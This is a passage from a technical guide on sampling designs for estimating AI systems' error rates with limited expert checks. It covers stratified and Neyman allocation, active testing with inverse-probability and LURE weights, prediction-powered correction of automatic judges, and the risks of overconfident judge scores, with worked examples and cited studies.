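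*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, the sequence of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needed a median of 4,021 checks. A textbook interval needed 1,481, but it relies on an approximation and was given the true variance. The paper's own sequence needed 814 uniform checks because it also uses the labels already checked to predict the rest. That works when errors follow a pattern. On two other datasets, the same method needed more than twice as many checks as the textbook interval.

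The planner can stop early without a special plan once the remaining checks can't change the decision. If five errors turn up in the first 80 of 200 checks, for example, the planner can't certify "below 5%" even if the other 120 are clean. The AICPA lets auditors stop at that point.

### How a uniform sample goes wrong

The most common fault is that the sample isn't random. Experts open whatever is at the top of the queue, yesterday's log, or the outputs that look quick to read. Even someone who tries to pick without bias produces what auditors call a haphazard sample, which the AICPA rules out for statistical conclusions because nobody can calculate each item's chance of selection. A planner can check for this fault by comparing the sample with known facts about the population. A uniform sample of 200 should contain about ten outputs from C, and fewer than one in 400 such samples would contain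 two or fewer by chance.

People who stop checking once they like the result leave signs, such as a sample size of 137 that no plan mentions, or a sample that was extended repeatedly until the result was acceptable. The remedy is to write down the sample size and the stopping rule before the first check.

Replacing awkward items is harder to spot because it often looks reasonable. A file is missing, a transcript runs to 300 pages, or the only specialist who could judge an answer is on leave, so someone substitutes an easier output. If the awkward outputs are wrong more often than the rest, the estimated error rate will be too low. The AICPA guide allows replacements for items that don't belong to the population, such as voided vouchers, but auditors must take the replacements in the order the random numbers were drawn. Under both this guide and the PCAOB standard, an item that belongs to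 the population ordinarily counts as a deviation if the auditor can't examine it.

That rule is safe for certification but can make an estimate too high, so a planner who wants an estimate can report the lowest and highest possible error rates. If experts find eight errors in a sample of 200 outputs and can't judge ten others, the error rate in the sample is between 4% and 9%. If someone kept the list of outputs originally drawn at random, comparing it with the outputs checked will show any substitutions.

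## Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

A uniform sample of 200 contains ten outputs from stratum C on average, but a particular sample could easily contain six or fifteen. Five extra outputs from C add roughly two extra errors, which raise the estimated error rate by a percentage point. Stratified sampling prevents these imbalances because the planner draws a fixed number of outputs at random from each stratum.

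### The estimate and its variance

Let N_h be the number of outputs in stratum h, N the total number, n_h the stratum's quota, and p̂_h the share of its checked outputs that are wrong. The stratified estimate weights each stratum by its true size:

p̂ = Σ (N_h/N) × p̂_h.

Suppose experts check 107 outputs from A, 60 from B and 33 from C, and find 1, 6 and 13 errors. That makes 20 errors in 200 checks, but 10% would be a poor estimate, because C supplied a sixth of the checks and holds only a twentieth of the outputs. The stratified estimate is

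0.80 × 1/107 + 0.15 × 6/60 + 0.05 × 13/33 = 4.2%.

The planner can get the same answer by adding up the number of outputs each error represents, which is about 75 in A, 25 in B and 15 in C. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, divides each result by the output's inclusion probability.

The estimate is unbiased whatever the quotas are, as long as every stratum gets at least one check. Poor quotas only make it less precise. Its variance is the sum of a separate term for each stratum, because the planner draws the samples independently. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, gives it as

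Var(p̂) = Σ (N_h/N)² × (S_h²/n_h) × (1 − n_h/N_h).

S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum. For outputs that are either right or wrong, S_h is very nearly √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the stratum's error rate. This gives 0.10 in A, 0.30 in B and 0.49 in C. The last factor, the finite-population correction, would lower the standard errors in this section by a few per cent at most, so the figures omit it.

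The variance formula has no term for differences between strata. If every output in A were right and every output in C were wrong, those two strata would add nothing to the variance.

Proportional quotas of 160, 30 and 10 give a standard error of 1.29 percentage points, compared with 1.43 for a uniform sample. A uniform sample would need about 246 checks to reach the same standard error.

### Deriving the Neyman rule

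Moving away from proportional quotas can make the estimate more precise. At 160/30/10, one more check in C lowers the variance about 24 times as much as one more check in A. The planner should therefore move checks from A to B and C until one more check would lower the variance equally in every stratum.

The method of Lagrange multipliers finds that point. Write W_h for N_h/N. The planner wants to minimise Σ W_h²S_h²/n_h while the quotas add up to n, so the function to minimise is

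L = Σ W_h²S_h²/n_h + λ(Σ n_h − n).

Setting its derivative with respect to each n_h to zero gives

W_h²S_h²/n_h² = λ, and so n_h = W_hS_h/√λ.

The left side of the first equation is the reduction in variance from one more check, and λ is the same for every stratum. Since the quotas must add up to n, the result is

n_h = n × N_hS_h / Σ N_jS_j.

This is Neyman allocation. The finite-population correction doesn't affect the rule, because it subtracts the same amount from the variance under any quotas.

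| Stratum | Outputs | S_h | N_h × S_h | Proportional quota | Neyman quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.099 | 796 | 160 | 107 |
| B | 1,500 | 0.300 | 450 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 500 | 0.490 | 245 | 10 | 33 |

The Neyman quotas reduce the standard error to 1.05 points. A uniform sample would need about 370 checks to match that. With the quotas, the experts also find about 20 errors instead of nine, and the standard error of C's own error rate falls from 15 points to less than nine.

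In the 1920s, Arthur Bowley's version of stratified sampling gave every member of the population the same chance of selection, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history in Statistics Canada's journal. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, dropped that condition and derived the optimal sample size for each stratum. Alexander Tschuprow had published the same result in 1923, but his paper was noticed only after Neyman's was published. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) still consider Neyman's paper pivotal because it turned the mathematics into practical plans for large-scale surveys.

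### Where the gain comes from

The variance of each design is one number divided by n, and comparing the three numbers shows when each step is worth taking:

| Design | Variance × n | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | p(1 − p) | 0.0412 |
| Proportional | Σ W_hS_h² | 0.0334 |
| Neyman | (Σ W_hS_h)² | 0.0222 |

The drop from the first row to the second equals Σ W_h(p_h − p)², which measures how much error rates differ between strata. The drop from the second to the third equals Σ W_h(S_h − S̄)², where S̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. So proportional quotas help whenever the strata have different error rates, but Neyman quotas improve on them only if the standard deviations also differ.

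For right-or-wrong outcomes, the standard deviations often don't differ much. The standard deviation is 0.50 at an error rate of 50% and 0.49 at 40% or 60%. If A, B and C had error rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, the Neyman quotas would be within one check of the proportional ones. Both designs would have a standard error of 3.47 points, against 3.50 for a uniform sample. Adding about two checks to the uniform sample would give the same improvement.

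Large gains require at least one big stratum where nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. Many AI systems in routine use probably produce such a stratum, but a deliberately difficult test may not.

### When some checks take longer

The rule so far assumes that every check costs the same. If a check in stratum h costs c_h and the planner has a total budget of money or hours, the same derivation with Σ c_hn_h as the constraint gives

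n_h ∝ N_hS_h / √c_h.

Because the allocation divides by the square root of the cost per check, a stratum where checks cost four times as much gets half as many as it would at equal cost, relative to the other strata.

Suppose a check takes 15 minutes in A or B but an hour in C, and the experts have 50 hours. The best quotas are 92 checks in A, 52 in B and 14 in C, which give a standard error of 1.23 points. Scaling down the 107:60:33 allocation to fit the 50 hours gives 1.29 points. Ignoring even a fourfold difference in checking time therefore increases the standard error only modestly, so a planner with rough time estimates needn't refine them.

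Cochran warns that this linear cost formula suits surveys where measuring each unit is most of the expense, not ones with heavy travel costs. Here, the equivalent of travel is the time an expert spends reading enough of a session to understand it before judging anything in it.

### Building strata from judge scores

The planner can form strata from anything known before the checks begin, such as task type, length or judge score, but not from the experts' verdicts. The usual method is to sort the outputs by judge score and cut the list into groups of equal size.

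The scores don't have to be accurate for this. A judge that gives 0.99 to outputs that are right 80% of the time, and 0.90 to outputs that are right 50% of the time, still separates more reliable outputs from less reliable ones. With proportional quotas, only the order of the scores matters.

As an alternative to equal groups, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) recommend k-means clustering in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. This method chooses boundaries so that scores vary as little as possible within each group. They prove that these boundaries also minimise the expected error of the estimate under proportional quotas if each score equals the true probability that the output is right. In their experiments on image classifiers, strata based on predicted accuracy generally worked better than strata based on what the images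 looked like.

Stratifying on a second variable can help if the judge makes different mistakes on different kinds of output. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, had ChatGPT score 25,996 school essays that humans had already scored, and formed eight strata from four score bands and two length bands. ChatGPT was too generous in every stratum, but it overrated long essays with low scores by only 0.55 points on average and short essays with high scores by 3.38.

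Most of the benefit comes from the first few strata. The best evidence is from Liu and colleagues' replays with 19 question-answering systems. With 50 checks per system and proportional quotas, two strata lowered the MSE by an average of 42% compared with no strata, five by 51% and ten by 53%.

Using too many strata can increase the error when checks are few. One dataset in the same study has four task groups, so ten score bands per group make 40 strata. With 100 checks, 30 of the strata got only two checks each, and the MSE was slightly higher than with five bands per group. The researchers suggest five to ten strata, or fewer for small budgets. In the running example, ten strata would get an average of 20 checks each.

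Every stratum needs at least two checks, because the planner can't estimate the variance within a stratum from a single result. Even with two checks, if a stratum has a 10% error rate, the planner will find no errors 81% of the time, and the estimated variance will then be zero.

Neyman quotas are rarely whole numbers. In the running example they are 106.8, 60.4 and 32.9, which round neatly to a total of 200, but with many strata the rounded quotas may not add up to the budget. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) points out that adjusting them by hand until they do isn't always optimal. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) describes an exact method by Tommy Wright. Every stratum starts with one check, and each further check goes to the stratum with the largest value of

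N_hS_h / √(n_h(n_h + 1)),

where n_h is the number of checks it has so far. This is the same procedure that the United States uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. To guarantee two checks per stratum, the planner starts every stratum at two.

A quota can also be larger than its stratum. With a budget of 4,000 checks, the Neyman rule would assign 657 to C, which has only 500 outputs. The planner should then check all of C and apply the rule again to divide the remaining 3,500 checks between A and B, repeating the step if another quota exceeds its stratum. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) proves that this procedure gives the lowest possible variance, ignoring rounding.

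### Strata help more reliably than unequal quotas

Proportional quotas rarely give a less precise estimate than simple random sampling. Neyman quotas require the standard deviation in every stratum, which the planner has to guess or estimate from judge scores or a first batch of checks. Several experiments have measured the benefit of stratifying separately from the benefit of unequal quotas.

Fogliato and colleagues did this early for computer vision, using ten strata to estimate one image classifier's accuracy on a range of tasks. Stratifying made no difference on one task but cut the number of labels needed to about a tenth on another. Proportional quotas were never worse than uniform sampling. Neyman quotas based on the classifier's raw confidence were sometimes worse, but they consistently matched or beat uniform sampling when based on a stronger model's confidence that had been corrected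 against known labels. That correction used labels for half of each dataset, which a planner with 200 checks and no earlier labels doesn't have.

Liu and colleagues tested language models on four sets of human judgements, one on the question-answering systems and three in which people had compared pairs of model answers. They revealed a quarter of the judgements in each replay, and compared splitting each natural group into ten score strata with not splitting by score.

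Dropping the strata raised the MSE by between 7% and 62% for the paired answers, and almost tripled it for some of the question-answering systems. Shuffling the scores at random, so that the strata contained no information, kept the MSE within about 0.1% of its value without strata, on average. Useless scores therefore add almost no error under proportional quotas.

After using the scores to form strata, a planner could also use them to correct the estimate for the judge's errors on the checked outputs. The researchers computed the best linear correction from the complete set of human judgements, but it lowered the MSE by only another 1.00–5.27% because the strata already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

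Unequal quotas had much larger effects. With Neyman quotas based on the judge scores alone, the MSE for the question-answering systems ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher than with proportional quotas. For the paired answers, it ranged from 7.1% lower to 3.9% higher.

These results partly reflect how much the MSE could be reduced. The best whole-number quotas, chosen with perfect knowledge of every stratum, would have lowered it by 8–69% for the question-answering systems, but by no more than 3.3% in two of the three datasets of paired answers. Even an excellent guess at the standard deviations would have helped very little in those two datasets.

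The essay data of Mozer and colleagues show the same thing. Their estimates start from ChatGPT's scores and correct them with the human ones, so S_h is the standard deviation of ChatGPT's errors rather than of the outcome. Humans read 30% of the essays in two collections, one from a trial of a teaching programme and one from the larger corpus of 25,996. The table gives the variance of each estimate relative to the variance if humans had read every essay:

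| Design | Teaching trial | Essay corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores only, random sample | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| With correction, random sample | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| With correction, proportional quotas | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| With correction, best possible quotas | 2.35 | 1.88 |

The last row assumes that the planner already knows how much ChatGPT's errors vary in each stratum. It is still only slightly better than the row above because the standard deviations were too similar. They ran from about 0.5 to 0.8 points in the corpus, and the reported stratum sizes imply that perfect quotas could reduce the variance due to sampling by only about 2%.

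The researchers also simulated 810 combinations of conditions. Stratifying helped when the judge's average error differed between strata, and unequal quotas helped further when the spread of its errors differed. When neither differed, stratifying did almost no harm. The researchers recommend proportional quotas as the default.

### A cautious rule that worked

The most favourable evidence for unequal quotas comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. Instead of judging the answers, they measured how difficult each question was for a smaller and cheaper model. The small model answers every question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If a share q_c of the answers falls in group c, the semantic entropy of the question is

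−Σ q_c log q_c.

It is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as they scatter. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the program divides the rest into four equal strata. For each stratum, the researchers then calculate p_h, the average share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group, and set the quotas by

n_h ∝ N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75).

The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation. It can't exceed 0.5, so the constant 0.75 always makes up most of the sum. Apart from rounding, no output is more than 1.67 times as likely to be checked as any other. The allocation is therefore much closer to proportional than the method's name suggests.

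On 3,000 academic questions, with budgets from 50 to 800 checks, proportional quotas reduced the average MSE to 91.4% of its level under uniform sampling, and this rule reduced it to 83.7%. Quotas based on the true standard deviations reduced it to 82.8%. On four benchmarks, the rule matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15–28% fewer checks (22.9% on average). For graduate-level science questions, for example, 22 checks with the rule were as precise as 30 with uniform sampling.

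Small differences in these results are probably noise. At a budget of 100, the new rule appeared to beat the quotas based on the true standard deviations by five percentage points, which in theory could happen only through rounding. The researchers also tried two, three, five and eight strata. Five did best, but it beat eight by less than two points on average. The gap of almost eight points between proportional quotas and the new rule is more convincing.

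All the questions had answers that a program could compare with a key, and the researchers leave open-ended work for later. The method also needs a small model that struggles with the same questions as the large one. The method may not transfer to a legal memo or a long coding session, where ten attempts can differ in wording and approach without any being wrong.

### How an overconfident judge starves a stratum

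Neyman quotas fail when the planner wrongly believes that a large stratum is nearly free of errors. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the usual estimate of the standard deviation from judge scores is √(s̄(1 − s̄)), where s̄ is the average score in the stratum. As s̄ approaches 1, this estimate approaches zero, and so does the quota.

The system with the 71.7% increase in the study by Liu and colleagues is an example of this. In its highest-scoring stratum, the judge was almost certain that the cited evidence supported every answer, but human raters agreed for only 77% of them. The Neyman rule cut that stratum's checks from 25 to five, which raised the stratum's contribution to the variance more than sixfold. The system with the 49.5% reduction had five low-scoring strata in which the human raters gave every answer the same verdict, so the rule could safely take checks away from them.

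Fogliato and colleagues found the same fault in the image dataset Pascal VOC 2007. The stratum with the highest confidence got too few checks, even though its outcomes varied considerably.

In the running example, suppose the judge's scores imply an error rate of 0.1% in A, while the true rate is 5%. The Neyman quotas are then 53, 95 and 52. The planner expects a standard error of 0.67 points, but the real one is 2.46. That is worse than the 1.78 from proportional quotas or the 1.86 from a uniform sample, which ignores the judge's scores.

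The checks may not reveal the problem. With only 53 checks in A, experts have about a one in 15 chance of finding no errors there. The estimate would then be around 3.5%, with an apparent standard error of 0.6 points, even though the true error rate is 7.5%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in the system with the under-sampled stratum, where nominal 95% intervals from 100 checks contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

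A judge can be right about most outputs and still cause this failure, because good quotas depend on whether it identifies the strata where human verdicts vary. To test the effect of confidence, Liu and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more or less extreme without changing the strata. The MSE rose in 26 of 27 cases when the probabilities were more extreme (0.8 became 0.94) and fell in 20 of 27 when they were less extreme (0.8 became 0.67).

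A planner can use the same softening as a precaution. For a right-or-wrong outcome with judged error probability p, the softened probability is √p / (√p + √(1 − p)). If the judged error rates in A, B and C are 0.1%, 10% and 40%, the softened rates are about 3%, 25% and 45%, and the quotas become 121, 57 and 22.

It is even simpler to take the average of the proportional and Neyman quotas. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of business surveys, examines such compromises and proves that the variance is nearly flat around the best one, so the exact mixture matters little. The table shows the standard error in percentage points for four sets of quotas. The planner assumes an error rate of 0.1% in A, and the columns give the true rate:

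| Quotas for A/B/C | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 160/30/10 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.78 |
| Neyman: 53/95/52 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Halfway: 107/62/31 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 1.83 |
| Neyman with softened scores: 121/57/22 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.77 |

The halfway quotas achieve most of the possible gain if the judge is right about A, and do only slightly worse than proportional quotas if it is badly wrong. Pure Neyman quotas are therefore hard to justify on judge scores alone. They make more sense when the planner has human verdicts on similar past outputs and can test the allocation on them before using any of the 200 checks.

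## Choosing single outputs by how unsure the automatic judge is

Stratified sampling gives every output in a stratum the same chance of being checked. If the judge scores each output separately, each output can instead get its own chance, so that experts spend most of their time on the outputs the judge is least sure about. Researchers first used this idea to train models and later adapted it to measure models, which requires different choices and an extra correction.

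### Training a model and measuring one

Active learning uses expert verdicts to train a model. In its common form, uncertainty sampling, the expert judges the outputs the model is least sure about, for example those with an estimated error probability closest to 50%. Active testing uses the verdicts to estimate the error rate of a system that stays fixed. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) found that the two purposes need quite different selection rules. One reason is that when the outcome on some kind of output is close to a coin toss, more verdicts on it teach a model little. A tester still can't ignore those outputs, because they add to the error rate.

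Uncertainty sampling also makes a simple average over the checked outputs misleading. In the running example, suppose the judge assigns each output an error probability equal to its stratum's error rate. The 200 least certain outputs then all come from C, and the average error rate among them would be about 40%, when the true rate is 4.3%. Kossen and colleagues warn that the distortion is worse for overconfident models, so it can also skew a comparison between two systems.

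A random draw that merely favours uncertain outputs has the same fault, but milder. The Neyman quotas, for example, give each output a 1.3% chance of being checked in A, 4.0% in B and 6.6% in C, and the simple average of the results was 10%.

### Weighting the checked outputs

Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias, as it did for unequal quotas. Let H be the expert's verdict (1 if the output is wrong, 0 if it is right) and π the output's inclusion probability. Let ξ be 1 if the expert checks the output and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of

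Hξ/π

over all N outputs. Over many repeated draws, ξ averages π, so Hξ/π averages H, whatever chances the planner chose. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, credits the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. With the chances above, the standard error is 1.11 percentage points, compared with 1.43 for a uniform sample.

Active testing usually draws outputs one at a time, so that the planner can adjust the chances after each verdict. An output then has a different chance at every step. Kossen and colleagues handle this with a weight called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth devised for active learning. If q is the chance of drawing a particular output at step m, and M is the total number of checks, the output's weight is

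v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

The estimate is the average of vH over the M checked outputs. At step m, N − m + 1 outputs are left, so (N − m + 1)q is the ratio of q to the chance an output would have if all those left were equally likely to be drawn. If they are equally likely, the ratio and the weight are both 1. In the running example, the first output drawn has a weight of about 0.5 if its chance was twice the average, and about 10 if its chance was a tenth of the average. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) weakens the adjustment when the checks cover most of the population, because little is then left to correct.

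Both methods need a random draw, because checking only the top of an uncertainty ranking leaves every other output with no chance of being checked. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes an alternative that allows a fixed ranking. It trains a second model on the checked outputs to predict the error on all the others, and uses the average prediction as the estimate. However, if that model's predictions are biased, the estimate is biased too.

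### Correcting the judge's ratings

Inverse-probability weighting uses the judge to choose the outputs and then throws its ratings away. Prediction correction keeps them. Let G be the judge's rating on the same scale as H, such as an error probability. Each output contributes

G + (H − G)ξ/π,

and the estimate is the average over all outputs.

Every output contributes the judge's rating to the estimate. A checked output also contributes the judge's error, divided by the inclusion probability so that it stands for the outputs nobody checked. Suppose the judge rates an output at 0.1, the inclusion probability is 4%, and the output is wrong. It contributes 0.1 + 0.9/0.04 = 22.6 if it is checked and 0.1 if it isn't. The average over repeated draws is 0.04 × 22.6 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 1, which is the expert's verdict. The judge's rating cancels out, so a bad judge can make the estimate less precise but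 can't bias it.

If every output has the same chance of being checked, this is essentially prediction-powered inference, the best-known version of the idea. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes the estimate as the judge's average over many outputs plus the average difference between expert and judge on the checked ones. A common refinement multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, so that at λ = 0 the estimate is the experts' average. In a large sample, the estimate with the best λ is never worse than that average.

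The benefit depends on how well the judge predicts the experts' verdicts. Kim calculates that if a judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in those verdicts, 65 expert checks combined with judge ratings of 2,000 outputs match the precision of 200 expert checks alone. Rating more outputs can't reduce the number of expert checks needed below 60, because only expert checks can measure the other 30% of the variance.

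### The square-root rule

The correction also changes which outputs deserve a check. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give the mean squared error of the corrected estimate for T outputs as

(1/T) × {Var(H) − E[(H − G)²] + E[(H − G)²/π]}.

Only the last term depends on the inclusion probabilities. Write u for the judge's expected squared error on a given output. The planner wants to minimise the average of u/π while the average of π stays at the share of outputs that the budget covers. With a Lagrange multiplier λ (unrelated to the weight above), as in the derivation of the Neyman rule, the condition for each output is

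u/π² = λ, and so π = √(u/λ).

An output's chance of being checked by an expert should therefore be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. An output with four times the expected squared error is only twice as likely to be checked.

If the rule gives some outputs a probability above 1, the planner makes the same adjustment as for a Neyman quota larger than its stratum.

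If G is a realistic error probability, u equals G(1 − G), which is largest when G is 50% and small when the judge is confident either way. Active testing without the correction would ideally draw outputs in proportion to their actual loss, so when estimating an error rate it would check only wrong outputs. A planner can't identify those in advance and has to use the estimated error probability. An output that is almost certainly wrong then has nearly the highest chance of being checked, whereas with the correction it has a low chance, because the judge's rating already counts it as an error.

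When the judge has only the three error rates to work with, the square-root rule gives each output the same chance of being checked as the Neyman quotas do. The standard error is 1.04 points, almost the same as with stratified sampling. Choosing single outputs can therefore beat stratified sampling with good strata only if the judge can distinguish between outputs within a stratum.

The judge's reliability also has to vary a good deal between outputs for this method to save many expert checks. Kim compares one sampling rate for all outputs with separate rates for two groups. If the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other, separate rates save up to 12.9% of the checks. If the figures are 60% and 30%, they save barely 2%.

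### When the judge costs money too

So far the judge's ratings have been free. If they aren't, the planner also has to decide how many outputs the judge should rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this for a budget that pays for both. Let c_g be the cost of a rating, c_h the cost of an expert check, and MSE the judge's mean squared error, E[(H − G)²]. If every rated output has the same chance of a check, the best chance is

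π = √{(c_g/c_h) × MSE/[Var(H) − MSE]}.

In the running example, Var(H) is 0.04115. Suppose a rating costs a hundredth of an expert check and the judge's MSE is 0.02. Then

π = √(0.01 × 0.02/0.02115) ≈ 9.7%.

A budget worth 200 expert checks would pay for about 1,865 judge ratings and 181 expert checks. The standard error would be 1.10 points, compared with 1.43 if the whole budget went to expert checks. Having the judge rate all 10,000 outputs would use half the budget and raise the standard error to about 1.4 points.

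The formula applies only if the judge's MSE is below Var(H) × c_h/(c_h + c_g), which is 0.0407 here. Above that limit, the judge isn't worth its cost and every output in the sample should go to an expert. The limit is hard to meet when errors are rare. A judge that only answers "right" or "wrong" and is correct 95% of the time has an MSE of 0.05, which is too high. In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues first calibrated the judge's ratings against known verdicts. This helps because the MSE of a calibrated probability is never higher than the variance of the outcome.

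The selective version puts each output's own expected squared error into the numerator:

π = √{(c_g/c_h) × u/[Var(H) − MSE]}.

The maximum is again 1, and if some outputs reach it, a computer has to search for the best cut-off. The judge that knows only the three error rates has an MSE of 0.033. Using this judge lowers the standard error from 1.43 to only 1.35 points at the best fixed rate, but to 1.12 with the selective rule.

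### What happened on real data

These calculations assume that the planner knows u. In practice u is an estimate, usually from the judge itself, and the results are much less consistent.

The most favourable results come from Angelopoulos and colleagues, who estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between language models. They had set the selection rule using comparisons between other models. To reduce the typical error to five percentage points, the selective rule needed about 40% of the budget of an expert-only sample, or about 50% on a subset containing only the comparisons on which the judge was most and least certain. But the "expert" in this test was the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, which are probably easier to predict than those of human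 experts.

The gains were smaller when the researchers had no earlier data and used the first 200 expert checks to set the rule. On one such dataset, which had human verdicts on question answering, selecting outputs by the judge's uncertainty was only slightly better than checking at the best fixed rate. A rule that used the judge's true errors often did far better than both, so the weak point was the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty.

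Merad and colleagues tried several methods on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations in which experts had marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour was risky. The true rate of risky behaviour was about 52.5%, but the automatic judge's estimate was 65.5%. With the correction, 100 expert verdicts were as informative as 143 to 157 verdicts without a judge. Sampling by the judge's stated confidence was no better than dividing the conversations by field, such as finance or programming. So most of the gain came from the correction, and a planner could have achieved the full gain without uncertainty scores.

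Methods that rely on weights alone have worked less well on generated text. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that LURE and uniform sampling are both unbiased, so LURE can do better only by choosing outputs that reduce the variance. In the study that used semantic entropy to set quotas, Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of LURE with 100 checks. One set each output's chance of selection by a small model's uncertainty about each successive word or word fragment, and the other by semantic entropy. Neither beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks.

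Uncertainty about words is a poor signal because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy avoids that problem, but it also failed as a way to choose single outputs. It did improve the estimates when the researchers used it to form strata and set quotas, so they attribute the failure to the weights. When the small model is confident about a question that is hard for the large model, the question gets a low chance of selection and a very large weight if it is selected.

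The most informative comparison is in the replays with 19 question-answering systems, where Liu and colleagues ran two published active methods with a nominal 250 checks per system. The first, a robust method, initially uses some checks to learn how far to trust the judge's uncertainty. It had a lower MSE than a uniform version of the same procedure for 18 systems, but a lower MSE than ten score strata with proportional quotas for only four. The second, a simpler method with a firm limit on the number of checks, had a lower MSE than the strata for seven.

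Both comparisons are fair, but they use different baselines. Selecting single outputs helps a planner who would otherwise sample uniformly. However, a planner who has judge scores can also sort the outputs into strata, which requires no pilot or estimate of the judge's errors and worked better for most of these systems. Any report that an active method saves half the checks should therefore state which method it was compared with.

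### Small probabilities and confident judges

The square-root rule is most fragile where the judge is most confident. Suppose the judge gives 1,000 of the outputs in A an error probability of one in a million, but ten of them are wrong. The rule gives each of these outputs a 0.014% chance of being checked, so each error the experts find among them counts as about 7,000 errors. In about 699 of 700 samples, the experts check none of the ten, so the estimate looks normal but is slightly too low. In the other sample, finding one of the ten adds 70 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

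The true standard error is 2.8 points, almost twice that of a plain uniform sample. But a planner who calculates it from a typical sample gets about 1 point, because that sample doesn't include the rare case that throws the estimate far off. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning it is correct on average across repeated samples, but any single sample can be badly wrong.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found this kind of instability with real judges in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. They used GPT-4o's annotations of texts to estimate how many news articles leaned to the right, how many headlines contained misinformation, and how hedging affects the politeness of a request. GPT-4o had also stated its confidence in each answer. Sampling in proportion to its stated doubt often produced wide intervals, because overconfident answers led to very small sampling probabilities.

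*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish criteria they can assess mechanically from those that need judgement. Four models from three companies sorted 832 criteria. For example, a few lines of code can check "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", while "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement. On clear cases, pairs of models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On criteria from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

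The models also made errors in the same direction. On a set of rules for an AI agent, the four models misclassified between 29% and 71% of the judgement criteria as mechanical. GPT-4o had the highest rate, although it had been the most cautious on the regulatory text, at 1%. A planner therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious on one text will be cautious on others.

Most of the reference answers came from a language model, so these percentages are rough. But agreement was also low, at 0.34 to 0.48, on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted. The study concerns kinds of criteria rather than confidence in particular answers, but there is a similar danger in showing experts only what a model flags as doubtful, because they never see a criterion that the model wrongly classifies as mechanical.

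Kossen and colleagues advise against using the system under test to estimate the uncertainty, because it can never disagree with itself. They found that a different type of model, or a group of models, often works better. Rhodes's results suggest that this has limits, since models from different companies shared the error on the agent's rules.

### Mixing in uniform sampling

The simplest protection is to reserve part of the budget for uniform sampling. If a share ρ of the checks is uniform, each output's chance is

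(1 − ρ) × its active chance + ρ × n/N,

and no weight can exceed N/(nρ). With 200 checks and a uniform share of 10%, the largest possible weight is 500.

The table shows the standard error of the corrected estimate, in percentage points. In the middle column, the judge's reported uncertainty matches the error rate of each stratum. In the last column, the judge also wrongly reports certainty about the 1,000 outputs in A.

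| Uniform share | Judge is right | Judge is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 2.81 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Using 10% of the checks on outputs picked uniformly at random does almost no harm if the judge is right and prevents most of the damage if it is wrong. A share of 50% still does little harm if the judge is right. The best share depends on how bad the judge's mistakes are, but in this example any share between 10% and 50% is much safer than none.

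Li and colleagues choose the share from data. They define a path from the active rule to uniform sampling and look for the point on it with the lowest estimated variance. The formula above is one such path. They recommend another, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities:

π(ρ) ∝ π^(1−ρ) × (n/N)^ρ.

Halfway along this path, a hundredfold difference between two outputs' chances of being chosen becomes tenfold. This path gave the best results of the three compared on a survey about the 2020 US presidential election.

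To find the best point between uniform sampling and the active rule, the planner needs an estimate of the judge's squared error on each output. If the planner also uses this estimate to set the active rule, the result will always be to use no uniform sampling, because the active rule is optimal if the estimate is correct. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the estimate may be wrong by up to a certain amount and choosing the point with the best worst case. This moved the rule close to uniform sampling when they had few early verdicts from which to learn the judge's errors, and back towards the active rule when they had more.

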